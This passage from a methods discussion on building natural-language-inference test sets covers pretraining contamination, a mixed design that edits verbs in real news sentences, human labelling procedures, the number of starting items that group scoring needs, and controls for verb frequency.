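A model may also have seen the source text in pretraining. BoOQA's true statements describe real events and most of its false ones presumably don't, so a model that remembers the news could answer without the evidence. In Levy/Holt's directional subset, the reversed pairs make answering from prior belief little better than chance, but in BoOQA it would nearly always give the right answer when the model remembered the event. The hypothesis-only test couldn't detect this because Li and colleagues had replaced the names with types such as "person" to keep memory from affecting the result.

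Using more recent text reduces the risk. Shaier and colleagues took about a day to build a set of 88,666 biomedical prompts from abstracts submitted after the newest of their biomedical models came out. BoOQA's program could also run on this month's news. The designer would have to repeat this for each new generation of models.

### A mixed design

A compromise is to take the premise from a corpus, change only the verb to make the hypothesis, and have people decide the label. For a test of verbs of motion, the designer could search recent news for sentences with general, specific and unrelated verbs, taking no more than one sentence from each article. These invented examples show the kinds of items that would result:

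| Premise from the news | Edited hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Two aid workers drove to the border on Tuesday | Two aid workers went to the border on Tuesday | yes |
| The mayor phoned the hospital after the fire | The mayor went to the hospital after the fire | no |
| The inspector never drove to the site | The inspector never went to the site | no |
| Reporters went to the courthouse on Monday | Reporters drove to the courthouse on Monday | no |
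| The couple never went to Spain | The couple never drove to Spain | yes |

The swap "drive → go" appears with both answers here, and so does "go → drive". Each hypothesis verb also appears with both answers. The designer gets this balance by searching real text for suitable premises, so nobody has to write awkward ones.

The labeling could follow *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*. In that study, three native speakers with no expertise in linguistics labeled two machine-written variants of each of 1,041 original items. Besides the usual three labels, they could choose "invalid" for an ungrammatical or unnatural sentence. If the majority gave both variants the original item's label, the researchers kept all of that item's variants. If only one variant matched, the researchers inspected the variants by hand, and if neither did, they discarded the item.

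For verb swaps in real sentences, people should label every item, because a word such as "never" can reverse the answer. Their majority label should replace the one the swap rule predicts. Shaik and colleagues instead kept only the 2,791 of 3,253 pairs on which the annotators' consensus matched the program's label. Applied to verb swaps, that filter would leave only items whose labels follow the swap rule.

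Group scoring requires more starting items because dropping one item makes its whole group unusable. Suppose the designer wants 300 groups of four items and has to drop 14% of the items because people disagree about them or find them unnatural. If the losses are independent, only 55% of the groups will keep all four items. The designer would then need to start with about 550 groups, or 2,200 items, and collect 6,600 judgments, with three annotators judging each item.

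The frequency cue has to be handled separately, because most general verbs in the corpus will be more common than the specific ones. The designer can look for pairs whose general verb is rarer, such as "buy" and "acquire", and report scores on them separately, though annotators will probably disagree about these pairs more often.
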